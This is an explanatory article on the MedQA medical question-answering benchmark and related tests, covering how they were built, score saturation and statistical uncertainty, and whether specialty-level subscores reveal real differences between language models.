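# MedQA and other medical question-answering benchmarks: what finer scores and more languages reveal about medical AI

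## What is MedQA, and what does its score report?

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and from websites that prepare students for them. Researchers use it to test how well computer programs answer medical questions. These programs are now nearly always large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. MedQA is a medical question-answering benchmark, a fixed list of items that each contain a question, its answer options and its official answer. The model picks an option for every item, and a script compares its picks with the official answers. The aggregate score is the model's accuracy, the share of correct picks across the whole list.

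The best models now score between 96% and 97% on the English part of MedQA. Human candidates need roughly 60% to pass the American exam that this part imitates. The score is popular largely because it is easy to produce and compare, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors cluster in one branch of medicine, whether a model that names diseases well also calculates doses well, or whether the same model would do as well in Yoruba.

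### One item, step by step

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes a question about a 57-year-old man whose right arm and leg have been weak for two months. He has started falling while out on errands, and some of his relatives have had muscle or joint problems. On examination, his forearm has wasted and the arm's reflexes are weak, while his leg is stiff and has a positive Babinski sign (the big toe bends upward when the examiner strokes the sole of the foot). The candidate must choose what is most likely associated with the cause of his symptoms: the HLA-B8 haplotype, the HLA-DR2 haplotype, a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in the gene SMN1, or a viral infection.

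None of the options names the man's disease, so whoever answers has to identify it first. Wasting and weak reflexes point to damage in the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Stiffness and the Babinski sign point to damage higher up, in the cells that run down from the brain. Both together, in a patient who is getting worse, suggest amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The official answer is SOD1, one of the genes that can be mutated when ALS runs in families. SMN1 is a plausible wrong answer because its mutations cause spinal muscular atrophy, but that disease affects only the lower nerve cells, so it would explain the signs in the man's arm but not those in his leg.

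Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of the American items and found that 98 described a patient and then asked a question about the case, a far higher share than in the Chinese-language parts of the collection. The search software of 2020 worked poorly on these items. It could often find a textbook passage that matched a distinctive set of symptoms, but when the question asked about a treatment or mechanism, it tended to return passages that helped identify the condition and none that covered the treatment or mechanism.

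### How the collection came together

Jin and colleagues gathered 61,097 questions: 12,723 from the United States, 34,251 from Mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan. They used both real and mock exam questions that were free to read online. For the American part, they scraped three study sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They removed duplicates and then randomly split each part into 80% for training models, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The American test set has 1,273 questions, and a "MedQA score" normally means accuracy on those.

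They also shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from every American and Mainland Chinese item, to stay within fair use under copyright law. The ALS item appears in the paper with five options, but items in the released set have four. Removing an option made the test a little easier, because a blind guess now succeeds 25% of the time instead of 20%, and the deleted option will sometimes have been the tempting one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 78.6% with five options and 81.4% with four.

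Since 2020, MedQA has also changed from an open-book test to a usually closed-book one. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 English textbooks for software to search. Two doctors checked 100 American questions and judged that the books held enough evidence for 88 of them. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave their models the question and the four options, with no search or tools.

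"MedQA" now usually means only the American part of the benchmark. This is the only part that Freyer and colleagues ran, and the only part included in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests.

The questions in MedQA's English part came from a third party with no connection to the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) programme, according to USMLE (2023), although they are often described as the exam itself. The USMLE is the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), written from the board that helps run the exam, adds that MedQA contains some officially released sample questions but that the vast majority came from preparation sites. The live exam is secret, and no AI system in the studies the paper reviewed had taken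 it. The exam also includes pictures, heart sounds and computer simulations of patient care, none of which MedQA tests. The 60% pass mark applies only loosely to MedQA, because the examiners do not set the standard as a percentage of correct answers and MedQA's questions may be easier or harder than theirs.

Some MedQA questions refer to images that the dataset lacks. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 questions as possible cases and rescored their models without them. The best score rose only from 96.86% to 96.91%, so this defect had little effect on it.

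### Neighbouring benchmarks

Papers usually report MedQA results alongside those from other benchmarks. MedMCQA holds more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects, and many of them test a single fact. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a published study and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe; experts labelled 1,000 of its questions. MMLU is a general exam collection covering 57 fields, of which medical researchers usually use six: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) combined these three benchmarks with MedQA and three sets of written-answer questions from the public, and named the suite MultiMedQA.

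### Scores from 2020 to 2026

MedQA was a great challenge in 2020, as Jin and colleagues said. Their best model on the American questions, a version of the language model BERT with extra training on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%, while guessing would score 25%. They gave no human score for comparison because candidates vary too much, from those who get nearly full marks to those who fail. Later papers do quote a human score, such as *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which takes 87% from earlier work as the expert level.

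Six years later Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, stopped running the benchmark on new models. In the final table on its *MedQA* page, dated April 16, 2026, OpenAI's o1 is first with 96.52%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%.

| When | System | Accuracy, US items | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
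| 2022 | Best model with MedQA-style fine-tuning | 50.3% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2022 | Codex, combining 100 sampled answers | 60.2% | *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4, public version | 81.4% | *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* |
| 2023 | GPT-4, unreleased base version | 86.1% | *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* |
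| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| April 2026 | o1 | 96.5% | Vals AI |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because some systems were given worked examples first, some took a vote over many attempts, and the BERT model used textbook passages. Two of the figures also tend to be cited imprecisely. One is the 86.1%, which belongs to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released, though Nananukul and Kejriwal list it just as GPT-4's.

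The 67.6% belongs to Google's Flan-PaLM and not to Med-PaLM, the medical model that Singhal and colleagues built from it. Med-PaLM's own score was almost the same, a preliminary 67.2%. What changed between the two was the quality of their written answers to questions from the public. A panel of clinicians judged that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, against 5.8% of Med-PaLM's and 6.5% of those that clinicians had written. So two models with practically equal exam scores differed about fivefold on something that matters a great deal more to a patient. (Singhal and colleagues still rated Med-PaLM below clinicians overall.)

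### Forty-four errors

At 96.52% accuracy, a model gets about 44 of the 1,273 test items wrong. These items are a sample of the questions that could have been written, so another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different count. The standard error is the usual estimate of this variation. It equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.9652 × 0.0348 / 1,273), or about 0.51 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

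The first and third models in the Vals AI table are 0.15 points apart. On 1,273 items that is two questions.

Vals AI in fact used 2,000 randomly chosen MedQA questions, more than the test set contains, so some must come from the training or development portions. With 2,000 questions, the errors number about 70 and the margin of error shrinks to about 0.8 points. These figures are approximate, since the published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 2,000 and each probably averages several runs or versions. The lead of o1 over Gemini then comes to three questions, which is too few to show that o1 is better. Because both models answered the same questions, a fair comparison uses only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. The most favourable case for o1 is that there were just three of these and it got all three right. Even then, two equally accurate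 models would produce a result that one-sided, in favour of either model, one time in four.

If the scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 1.1 points, which covers the first dozen entries in the table. A proper item-by-item comparison might separate a few of them. In October, Freyer and colleagues found similarly close scores on the official test set. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 items correctly (95% interval 95.75% to 97.68%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 1,232.

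MedQA is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Vals AI archived the test for this reason, remarking that almost all recent models scored above 95%. That is slightly overstated, since only 13 of the 95 models in the table did, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. o1's top score is a better sign of saturation, because OpenAI previewed the model in September 2024 and nothing Vals AI tested over the next year and a half beat it. Errors in the official answers may also put the practical maximum below 100%.

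The one-point margin covers only chance in which questions are in the test, and differences in how people run it can change scores far more. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% with Vals AI, 83.8% with Freyer and colleagues, and 89.9% with Nananukul and Kejriwal. Wording, answer format and hosting service all differed between the three runs, and any of them could explain the gaps. Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65% with Vals AI, far worse than guessing, and Vals AI notes that the model struggled to give its answer in the required form. Freyer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 with its step-by-step reasoning on (94.5%) and off (85.0%). They also allowed up to ten retries when a model returned no usable answer, which alone raised GLM-5's score from 89.7% to 95.0%. Readers should probably distrust even gaps of several points between scores from different papers.

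MedQA is still useful for comparing weaker models, even though scores at the top are saturated. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026. The top four had overlapping intervals, but the smaller models, which a hospital could run on its own machines, scored from 67.5% to 94.0%. Freyer and colleagues chose MedQA for a similar reason. They wanted a controlled comparison between ordinary language models and a cheaper type that only picks among fixed options, and the cheaper type scored from 67.7% to 89.1%. Independent researchers still use the benchmark in late 2026, mostly to compare models that are not at the frontier.

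Not every medical question-answering benchmark is saturated. The best model Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on MedMCQA scored 83.8%, about six points below the expert level they cite. They also count PubMedQA as unsaturated because its best score is 81.6%. But GPT-4 had already scored 81.2% on it in 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the 14 models on MedQA, outscored the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro by 77.8% to 76.0%. PubMedQA therefore hardly separates strong models from weak ones, which is also the problem with a saturated benchmark.

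### From exam score to bedside

Readiness means having evidence that a system is safe and useful for a stated clinical use, in a stated place and language. An exam score is at most a small part of that evidence, but companies and newspapers have often treated it as much more.

In January 2023 the news site MedPage Today reported that AI had passed the US Medical Licensing Exam. One study behind such headlines, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT on official sample questions and found that it scored at or near the passing threshold. The study suggested that language models might assist with medical education and potentially with clinical decisions. Yaneva and colleagues later pointed out that the study's higher figures left out the questions on which ChatGPT gave no clear answer. The real exam counts a missing answer as wrong, and under that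 rule ChatGPT scored 36.1%, 56.9% and 54.9% on the three steps, all below 60%. When Yaneva and colleagues put 377 sample questions to ChatGPT three times each, it mostly scored above 60%, but it answered a fifth of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

That July, OpenEvidence (2023), which makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said that single-point differences mattered greatly because each extra correct answer was knowledge that "could translate into life or death for a patient" if a physician used the system as a co-pilot. According to the company's website, the test used 325 official sample questions without images, rather than MedQA. At 90% accuracy on 325 questions, the margin of error is more than three percentage points, so a one-point difference, or about three questions,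 could easily be due to chance. The announcement also said the system made 31% fewer errors than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but OpenEvidence conceded on its website that no direct comparison was possible because Google had reported only a MedQA score.

By August 2025 OpenEvidence was reporting a score of 100% on the USMLE. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that people shared the result widely as evidence of the platform's ability, and wonders whether they would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the score had been bad. Nadler had become more careful. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, he agreed that an exam score was not the best way to judge the product in a clinical context, and described the result as useful to students preparing for the exam. The following year a paper in *Nature Medicine* ranked general-purpose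 models above OpenEvidence on popular medical benchmarks. The company replied that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because the other models had already been exposed to the questions.

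## How do medical benchmarks divide up clinical knowledge?

To find out where a model's last few dozen errors on MedQA lie, researchers first have to sort the questions into groups. Jin and colleagues released the questions without specialty labels, and the closest their paper comes to a breakdown is its hand count of patient cases. Any specialty score for MedQA therefore depends on labels that somebody added later.

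A question usually has more than one sensible label. The one about the man with ALS could go under medicine, the nervous system, neurology or genetics, and it is only partly about diagnosis.

### By subject, organ, specialty or task

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) groups its Indian entrance-exam questions by the subjects of a medical degree. Its results list 21 subjects, including one called "Unknown". Some are sciences that students learn before they see patients, such as anatomy and biochemistry, while others are clinical specialties, such as surgery and psychiatry. A question about insulin could belong to biochemistry, physiology, pharmacology or medicine, depending on who labels it.

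USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, the outline for the first of the three American medical licensing exams, divides questions mainly by organ system, such as the cardiovascular system. A few headings cover subjects that belong to no organ system, such as biostatistics and communication. Each heading has a planned share of the exam. The examiners also sort the same questions by competency and by discipline. The disciplines overlap so much that even the lowest planned shares for pathology, physiology and the rest add up to 135%.

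Medical questions can be grouped by specialty, according to the kind of doctor who would deal with the problem. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped questions from MedQA and MedMCQA this way and called the result S-MedQA. They did so because a specialised hospital mostly wants to know how a model performs in one or a few specialties.

Questions can also be grouped by the clinical work involved rather than by branch of medicine. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) sorted 1,810 questions into diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and "other". A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched those of one of the researchers on 94 of 100 sampled questions. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content*, the outline for the second licensing exam, uses finer categories, with separate shares for drug treatment (8–12%), laboratory and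 diagnostic studies (13–17%) and prognosis (5–9%), among others. Both lists cover only work that multiple-choice questions can test, so neither includes writing a clinic note.

CMExam, a collection of 68,119 questions from China's national licensing exam, combines several of these schemes. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023), the test questions carry labels of five kinds:

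- a disease group, from the World Health Organization's international classification (27 groups)
- a hospital department, from a Chinese government directory (36)
- a discipline, such as pharmacy or dentistry (7)
- a competency, such as diagnosis or treatment (4)
- a difficulty level, from how often human test takers got the question right (5)

GPT-4 proposed labels for the questions, and two medical professionals checked them. About a third of the test questions did not fit any disease group, and 27% did not fit any department.

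CMExam labels the same questions in several ways, so it shows how much the pattern of scores depends on the grouping. GPT-4 scored 61.6% overall. Its scores ranged from 44.3% to 74.4% across disease groups, from 56.5% to 70.1% across the four competencies, and from 27.2% to 74.6% across difficulty levels. Its performance therefore looks fairly even across competencies but uneven across disease groups.

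The department scores should be read more cautiously. The paper reports leaving out departments with 50 questions or fewer, but intensive care, where GPT-4 did worst at 33.3%, may have had only three. All four models' averages and spreads in that department exactly match values that three questions and three runs could produce.

### Adding specialty labels to MedQA

Yan and colleagues started with the 55 medical specialties that the European Union recognises, plus an "Others" option. They gave each question to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to choose one. In early trials with a single prompt, only about 75% of the labels were right, so the researchers wrote five prompts. One just asked for a classification. Another told the model that it was a medical student in an exam and asked which specialty's knowledge would help most. Used separately, the prompts produced the right label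 72.8% to 80.2% of the time.

The researchers then treated the five answers as votes. In their own version, they assigned a question a specialty if at least three prompts agreed on it. They also released the individual votes so that others could require four or five.

| Votes required | Labels that were correct | Questions that received a label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| At least 4 | 94.8% | 69.0% |
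| All 5 | 97.8% | 49.2% |

A medical expert produced these figures by checking 1,000 random questions from the training portion. With three votes, about 891 questions get a label, and about 82 of those labels are wrong. With five votes, 492 get a label, and about 11 are wrong. Requiring five votes instead of three therefore removes about 71 wrong labels, but also about 328 correct ones.

Raising the requirement from three votes to five also changes the mix of questions. Cardiology keeps 71% of its training questions, but emergency medicine keeps only 39% and respiratory medicine 32%. Most of the questions removed are on the border between specialties, so the cleaner version is a less typical sample of the exam.

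The accuracy figures are probably a little high. The expert left out questions where the most relevant specialty was unclear, and judged labels that GPT-3.5 had already proposed, and it is easier to accept a suggested label than to choose one from scratch. This is less of a problem because the expert labelled all the validation and test questions by hand, so errors in the vote mainly affect the training data. Yan and colleagues needed that data for an experiment on whether training a model on one specialty helps it most in that specialty.

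Finally, the researchers removed 3,518 questions that GPT-3.5 had placed under "Others", such as one about the design of a breast-screening trial, and then kept only specialties with more than 500 questions. This left 15 of the 55 specialties and about 70% of the original test questions. The remaining specialties range from cardiology, with 3,000 training questions, to dermatology, with 531. Ophthalmology, urology and geriatrics were among those dropped, so S-MedQA provides no scores for them.

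### Questions that fit two specialties

If errors had been independent across the five prompts, all five would have produced the right answer on about 24% of the questions. They did so on about 48%, probably because some questions clearly belong to one specialty, such as cardiology, however the prompt is worded, while others don't clearly belong to any.

Yan and colleagues found that most of the questions that failed to get three votes were ambiguous in this way. In one, an ambulance brings in a 78-year-old man who has suddenly lost strength on his right side and has trouble speaking. A scan shows no bleeding in the brain, a drug relieves his symptoms, and the candidate must name the drug. The expert thought both neurology and emergency medicine applied. With a single label, the answer would count toward only one specialty even though it needed both, and leaving the question out would remove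 a common emergency from the test.

The researchers therefore tried to give each question all the specialties that applied. They used conformal prediction, a method that takes examples with known answers and works out from them how strong the support for a label must be before it counts. It went as follows:

1. The expert listed the relevant specialties for 300 questions, and three medical students did the same for 100 questions each. Their lists overlapped well.
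2. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a single specialty 20 times per question. Each specialty's score was one minus the share of the 20 answers that named it, so a low score meant strong support.
3. They set aside 200 of the questions to find a cut-off, which they placed at the 90th percentile of the scores.
4. A new question then received every specialty whose score was below the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.8, for example, a specialty would need at least five of the 20 answers.

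On the remaining 100 questions, the method assigned an average of 1.55 specialties per question. Of these labels, 69% were correct, but the method found only 52% of the specialties that applied and got the complete list right for only 24 questions.

These figures also suggest that one label is often too few. If they are averages over all the labels pooled, the correct lists averaged about two specialties per question (1.55 × 0.69 / 0.52 ≈ 2.1). The expert's single labels are still probably the safer basis for specialty scores, as long as readers remember that a "cardiology" question often involves another specialty too.

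### How group scores make up the aggregate

Once every item belongs to exactly one group, the aggregate score follows from the group scores:

aggregate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the items × accuracy in the group)

This formula counts correct answers. A group with 200 of 1,000 items and 90% accuracy contributes 0.2 × 90%, or 18 percentage points, to the overall score, which is its 180 correct answers divided by 1,000. The formula fails if items have several labels, because the shares then add up to more than 100%.

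The shares can be very unequal. For *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined MedQA's American test set with 4,183 questions from MedMCQA and 2,450 from MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark. They used the 7,906 questions for MEDIRT, a method for estimating a model's ability on each topic. A language model sorted the questions under the 11 headings of the Step 1 outline. The table compares each topic's share of the questions with the share USMLE plans for the real exam. The last column assumes that a model scoring 90% on every topic falls to 50% on the topic in that row.

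| Topic | Items | Share of pool | Planned share of Step 1 | Fall in aggregate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal and skin | 1,693 | 21.4% | 8–12% | 8.6 |
| Multisystem disorders | 1,012 | 12.8% | 8–12% | 5.1 |
| Reproductive and endocrine | 926 | 11.7% | 12–16% | 4.7 |
| Behavioural health and nervous system | 849 | 10.7% | 10–14% | 4.3 |
| Blood and immune | 743 | 9.4% | 9–13% | 3.8 |
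| Human development | 658 | 8.3% | 1–3% | 3.3 |
| Cardiovascular | 606 | 7.7% | 7–11% | 3.1 |
| Respiratory and renal | 545 | 6.9% | 11–15% | 2.8 |
| Gastrointestinal | 471 | 6.0% | 6–10% | 2.4 |
| Biostatistics and population health | 294 | 3.7% | 4–6% | 1.5 |
| Communication | 109 | 1.4% | 6–9% | 0.6 |

If the model gets much worse at communication questions, it loses about 44 correct answers and its aggregate score drops from 90% to 89.4%, a change few readers would notice. If its accuracy falls by the same amount on musculoskeletal and skin questions, it loses 677 correct answers and the aggregate drops to 81.4%.

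The formula also limits how low accuracy on any one topic can be when the aggregate is high. At 96.5% overall, only 3.5% of the answers are wrong. Even if all of them were in a topic with 21.4% of the items, accuracy on that topic would be about 84%. For a topic with 10% of the items, the minimum is 65%, and for one with less than 3.5%, every answer could be wrong. A very high aggregate is therefore decent evidence that a model does well on large topics. Finer scores are most likely to reveal a serious weakness in small topics, which also have the fewest questions to measure it by.

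Mislabelled questions also affect small topics the most. One expert checked MEDIRT's labels, and Luo and colleagues report an error rate of 1%, which would be about 79 questions in the whole pool. If 20 of those were wrongly labelled as communication, they would make up nearly a fifth of that topic.

Another way to combine the scores is to give each group equal weight, whatever its size. With 11 topics, each counts for 9.1%, and a 40-point fall in any of them lowers the average by 3.6 points. Luo and colleagues did something close to this by drawing 100 questions from each topic and averaging the 11 ability estimates, which put the models' scores on a common scale. This is a reasonable way to keep communication from having almost no effect on the average. It is less clear why they describe equal weights as in accordance with the USMLE specifications, since the target shares in the outline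 are 12–16% for reproductive and endocrine questions and 1–3% for human development.

Equal weights also have a weakness, because they depend on how the categories are divided. The outline puts musculoskeletal and skin topics under one heading. Giving each its own heading would almost double their combined weight, even if the questions and answers stayed the same.

### Exam shares and patient shares

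There is little reason to expect either kind of average to match the patients a doctor sees. Examiners divide up the questions according to what they think candidates should know. On Step 1, which covers basic science, USMLE plans for 60–70% of the questions to test the application of foundational science, but a doctor's day is not divided that way.

MedMCQA is even further from the US outline. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists the subjects of the benchmark's 6,150 test questions. Dentistry is the largest, at 19.6%, while medicine has 6.1%, so dentistry counts more than three times as much as internal medicine towards a model's score. Dentistry may also help to explain the odd shares in MEDIRT's pool, over half of which comes from another part of MedMCQA. The US outline has no heading for dentistry, so the labelling model had to put any dental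 questions under other headings.

Benchmarks do not always keep the proportions of subjects in the exams they draw on. Pal and colleagues removed questions with images or tables so that every remaining question could be answered from text alone. They also filtered out questions containing certain words, including "graph", "map" and "India". *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* describes a collection of 96,161 questions from which nearly 30,000 were dropped, some as duplicates and others because they relied on images or tables. The paper acknowledges that removing questions with images or tables may have unbalanced the dataset. Fields that depend on pictures, such as radiology and dermatology, presumably lost the most questions.

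A hospital could weight each topic by its share of the hospital's own cases instead of its share of the exam. Suppose a model scores 95% on everything except pregnancy and childbirth, where it scores 75%. USMLE plans to devote 3–7% of Step 2 CK to that topic. At 5%, the model's overall score would be 94%, which would badly mislead an antenatal clinic because the relevant score for its patients is 75%. The clinic needs the score for that topic, based on enough questions to be reliable.

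Weighting conditions by how many patients have them isn't ideal either. Missing a case of meningitis does far more harm than misnaming a harmless rash, so an emergency department would want to give some rare conditions much more weight than their frequency alone would give them.

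## Are the differences between specialties real or noise?

A score for one topic is based on far fewer questions than the aggregate score, so chance affects it more. This matters for MEDIRT, in which Luo and colleagues tested 80 models on 1,100 questions, 100 from each of 11 topics. They concluded that models are stronger in some topics than in others, which the aggregate score hides.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

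Accuracy counts every question equally. Luo and colleagues instead used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam boards use to estimate the properties of candidates and questions together. In its two-parameter form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. A candidate whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

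Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. A correct answer raises the ability estimate more if the question has high discrimination, meaning that strong models mostly get it right and weak ones mostly get it wrong. The formula doesn't account for guessing, which is a slight weakness because models can get some multiple-choice questions right by chance.

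Luo and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each of the 11 topics, so every model received an ability estimate for each. GPT-5 led in 8 topics. Claude 3 Opus ranked only 23rd overall but came first in communication, the kind of result that makes topic scores look valuable.

The top five models were in the same order whether ranked by accuracy or by the more elaborate method's ability estimates. A later version of MEDIRT, with 71 models, compares both rankings with six outside medical benchmarks. The ability ranking agreed with them slightly better on average, with a rank correlation of 0.564 against 0.541 (1 would mean an identical order), but none of the six differences was statistically significant.

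### The luckiest of 80 models

With 100 questions, a topic score has a 95% margin of error of ±9.8 points at 50% accuracy, ±8.5 points at 75% and ±5.9 points at 90%. Two models eight points apart on communication could easily rank in the opposite order on another 100 questions.

Looking for the best model on each topic makes the problem worse. If 80 models all had a true accuracy of 60% and made their mistakes independently, the highest score on 100 questions would average about 72%. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which weakens the effect, but the top score will still usually overstate that model's true accuracy. MEDIRT also produces 880 topic scores (80 models times 11 topics), and about 44 of those would fall outside their 95% margins by chance alone.

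In the later version, Luo and colleagues first removed questions that did not seem to measure the same thing as the others in their topic, which left communication with only 31 of its 100 questions. The most striking specialist is now Kimi K2. It ranks 12th overall, but its ability in communication is 2.04, compared with 1.05 for GPT-5. With 31 questions, the margin of error at 70% accuracy is 16 points. Kimi K2 may well be better than GPT-5 at these questions, but the most striking example changed when the models and questions changed, as one would expect if the first example had stood out partly by luck.

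Abilities are also hard to compare across topics, because item response software normally sets the average ability of all the tested models to zero in each topic. The later version calls communication a general weakness because the top 15 models average only 0.89 there, against 1.25 in human development. On that scale, the lower figure means that the top 15 are less far ahead of the other models in communication. They could still answer a larger share of questions correctly in communication than in any other topic. Estimates based on few questions also usually shrink toward the average, so the cut to 31 questions may explain part of the low figure.

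### High reliability, uncertain profiles

Luo and colleagues report high reliability for their measurements. Reliability is the share of score variation that comes from real differences between test takers, and it depends heavily on who takes the test. In the 71-model version, overall accuracy ranged from 14.8% to 74.5%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 5 points to a 100-question score. If true topic scores vary as much as overall accuracy does, the reliability of a single topic score is about 11² / (11² + 5²), or 0.83.

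Most of that comes from the gap between very strong and very weak models. If a hospital tested only leading models, with true scores around 75% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of the same 100 questions would be about 0.32. The questions would still separate GPT-5 from an old 7-billion-parameter model, but the hospital probably wouldn't be considering the older model.

A study from Peking University shows how badly comparisons between specialties can go wrong. In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on 2,809 questions from a Chinese national question bank, which experts had labelled with 22 subjects. The test as a whole had a reliability of 0.99. The researchers then treated each subject as either mastered or not. They worked out how an ideal candidate with each possible combination of mastered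 subjects would answer, and assigned each model the combination whose ideal answers were closest to its own.

By this method, all 41 models had mastered 15 subjects, including cardiology, and none had mastered liver disorders. Zheng and colleagues call the result a "stark warning" against using such models in a liver department. But there were only 15 liver questions, and a model that got 12 of them right would have a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 55% to 93%. Pharmacology had six questions, and neuroscience and radiology had three each.

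The differences in mastery rates are small too. Pharmacology's 97.56% and emergency medicine's 95.12% differ by only one model. The method also classified Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the lowest-scoring models, as having mastered at least 17 of the 22 subjects. Yet it classified OpenAI's o1, which answered 91% of the questions correctly, as not having mastered liver disorders. A faulty classification seems more likely than every model having the same gap in its knowledge.

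### When does a subscore add information?

Exam boards have the same problem with human candidates, who want to know which subjects to revise. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, explain the idea in terms of a future exam. A cardiology subscore, for example, adds value only if it predicts a candidate's result on a new cardiology test better than the total score does.

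If candidates who are good at cardiology are nearly always good at everything else, a candidate's total score is a better guide to their cardiology than their score on a few cardiology questions. The total is based on many more questions.

Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states the rule compactly. A subscore has added value if its reliability is greater than the total score's proportional reduction in mean squared error. That reduction measures how much better the total predicts the true subscore than a guess of the group average for everyone would. It can be calculated as

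reduction = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

If a topic like those in MEDIRT has the reliability of 0.83 from above, and the total on 1,100 questions has a reliability of 0.98, the total is the better guide to the topic when the true topic score and the true total correlate above about 0.92. At a correlation of 0.95, the reduction is 0.95² × 0.98, or 0.88, which is more than 0.83. At 0.85, it is only 0.71, so the topic score is the better guide. With only 31 questions, the topic's reliability drops to about 0.60, and the correlation would have to be below 0.78 for the topic score to be the better guide.

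Many subscores on human exams add no useful information beyond the total score. Feinberg and Wainer examined a residency exam and a public health exam, each with six subscores. A subscore was useful if its reliability exceeded the proportional reduction in error from estimating it with the total score. Only four of the 12 met this standard, two of them narrowly. One subscore on the residency exam had a fairly good reliability of 0.73 but added nothing, because its correlation with the rest of the exam was 0.97 after correction for measurement error. Another met the standard easily because its corrected correlation was only 0.41.

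They also offer a shortcut that exam designers can use in advance:

value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × (subscore reliability) − 0.67 × (corrected correlation with the rest of the test)

A ratio above 1 means that the subscore adds value. With a reliability of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.95, the ratio is 0.94.

Haberman also considered estimates that combine the two scores. Suppose we expect a model to get 50% on communication based on its total score, but it gets 64% on the 100 communication questions. With the same reliabilities and a correlation of 0.95, the best estimate of its true communication score is about 55%, only about a third of the way from the expected score to the observed one.

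The rule describes a group of test takers, so it can miss a single unusual one. If a developer had removed all dentistry from a model's training text, its dentistry score would be worth reporting even if that subscore added nothing for other models. The rule's inputs are also estimates, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the usual calculation ignores their sampling variability. Sinharay had proposed statistical tests to deal with this. For AI models, the uncertainty is probably larger than their number suggests, because many come from the same few companies and share training data and methods.

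Whether the differences between specialties in MEDIRT are real depends largely on how strongly the true topic scores correlate. Luo and colleagues considered fitting all 11 topics in one joint model, which would have estimated those correlations directly. They report that the model was unstable and cite highly correlated dimensions as a reason. The instability is a sensible reason to fit the topics separately, but the high correlations undermine the claim that the profiles are very uneven.

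### One general ability?

Several recent studies have looked for a general factor in AI scores, a single ability that explains why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 general benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

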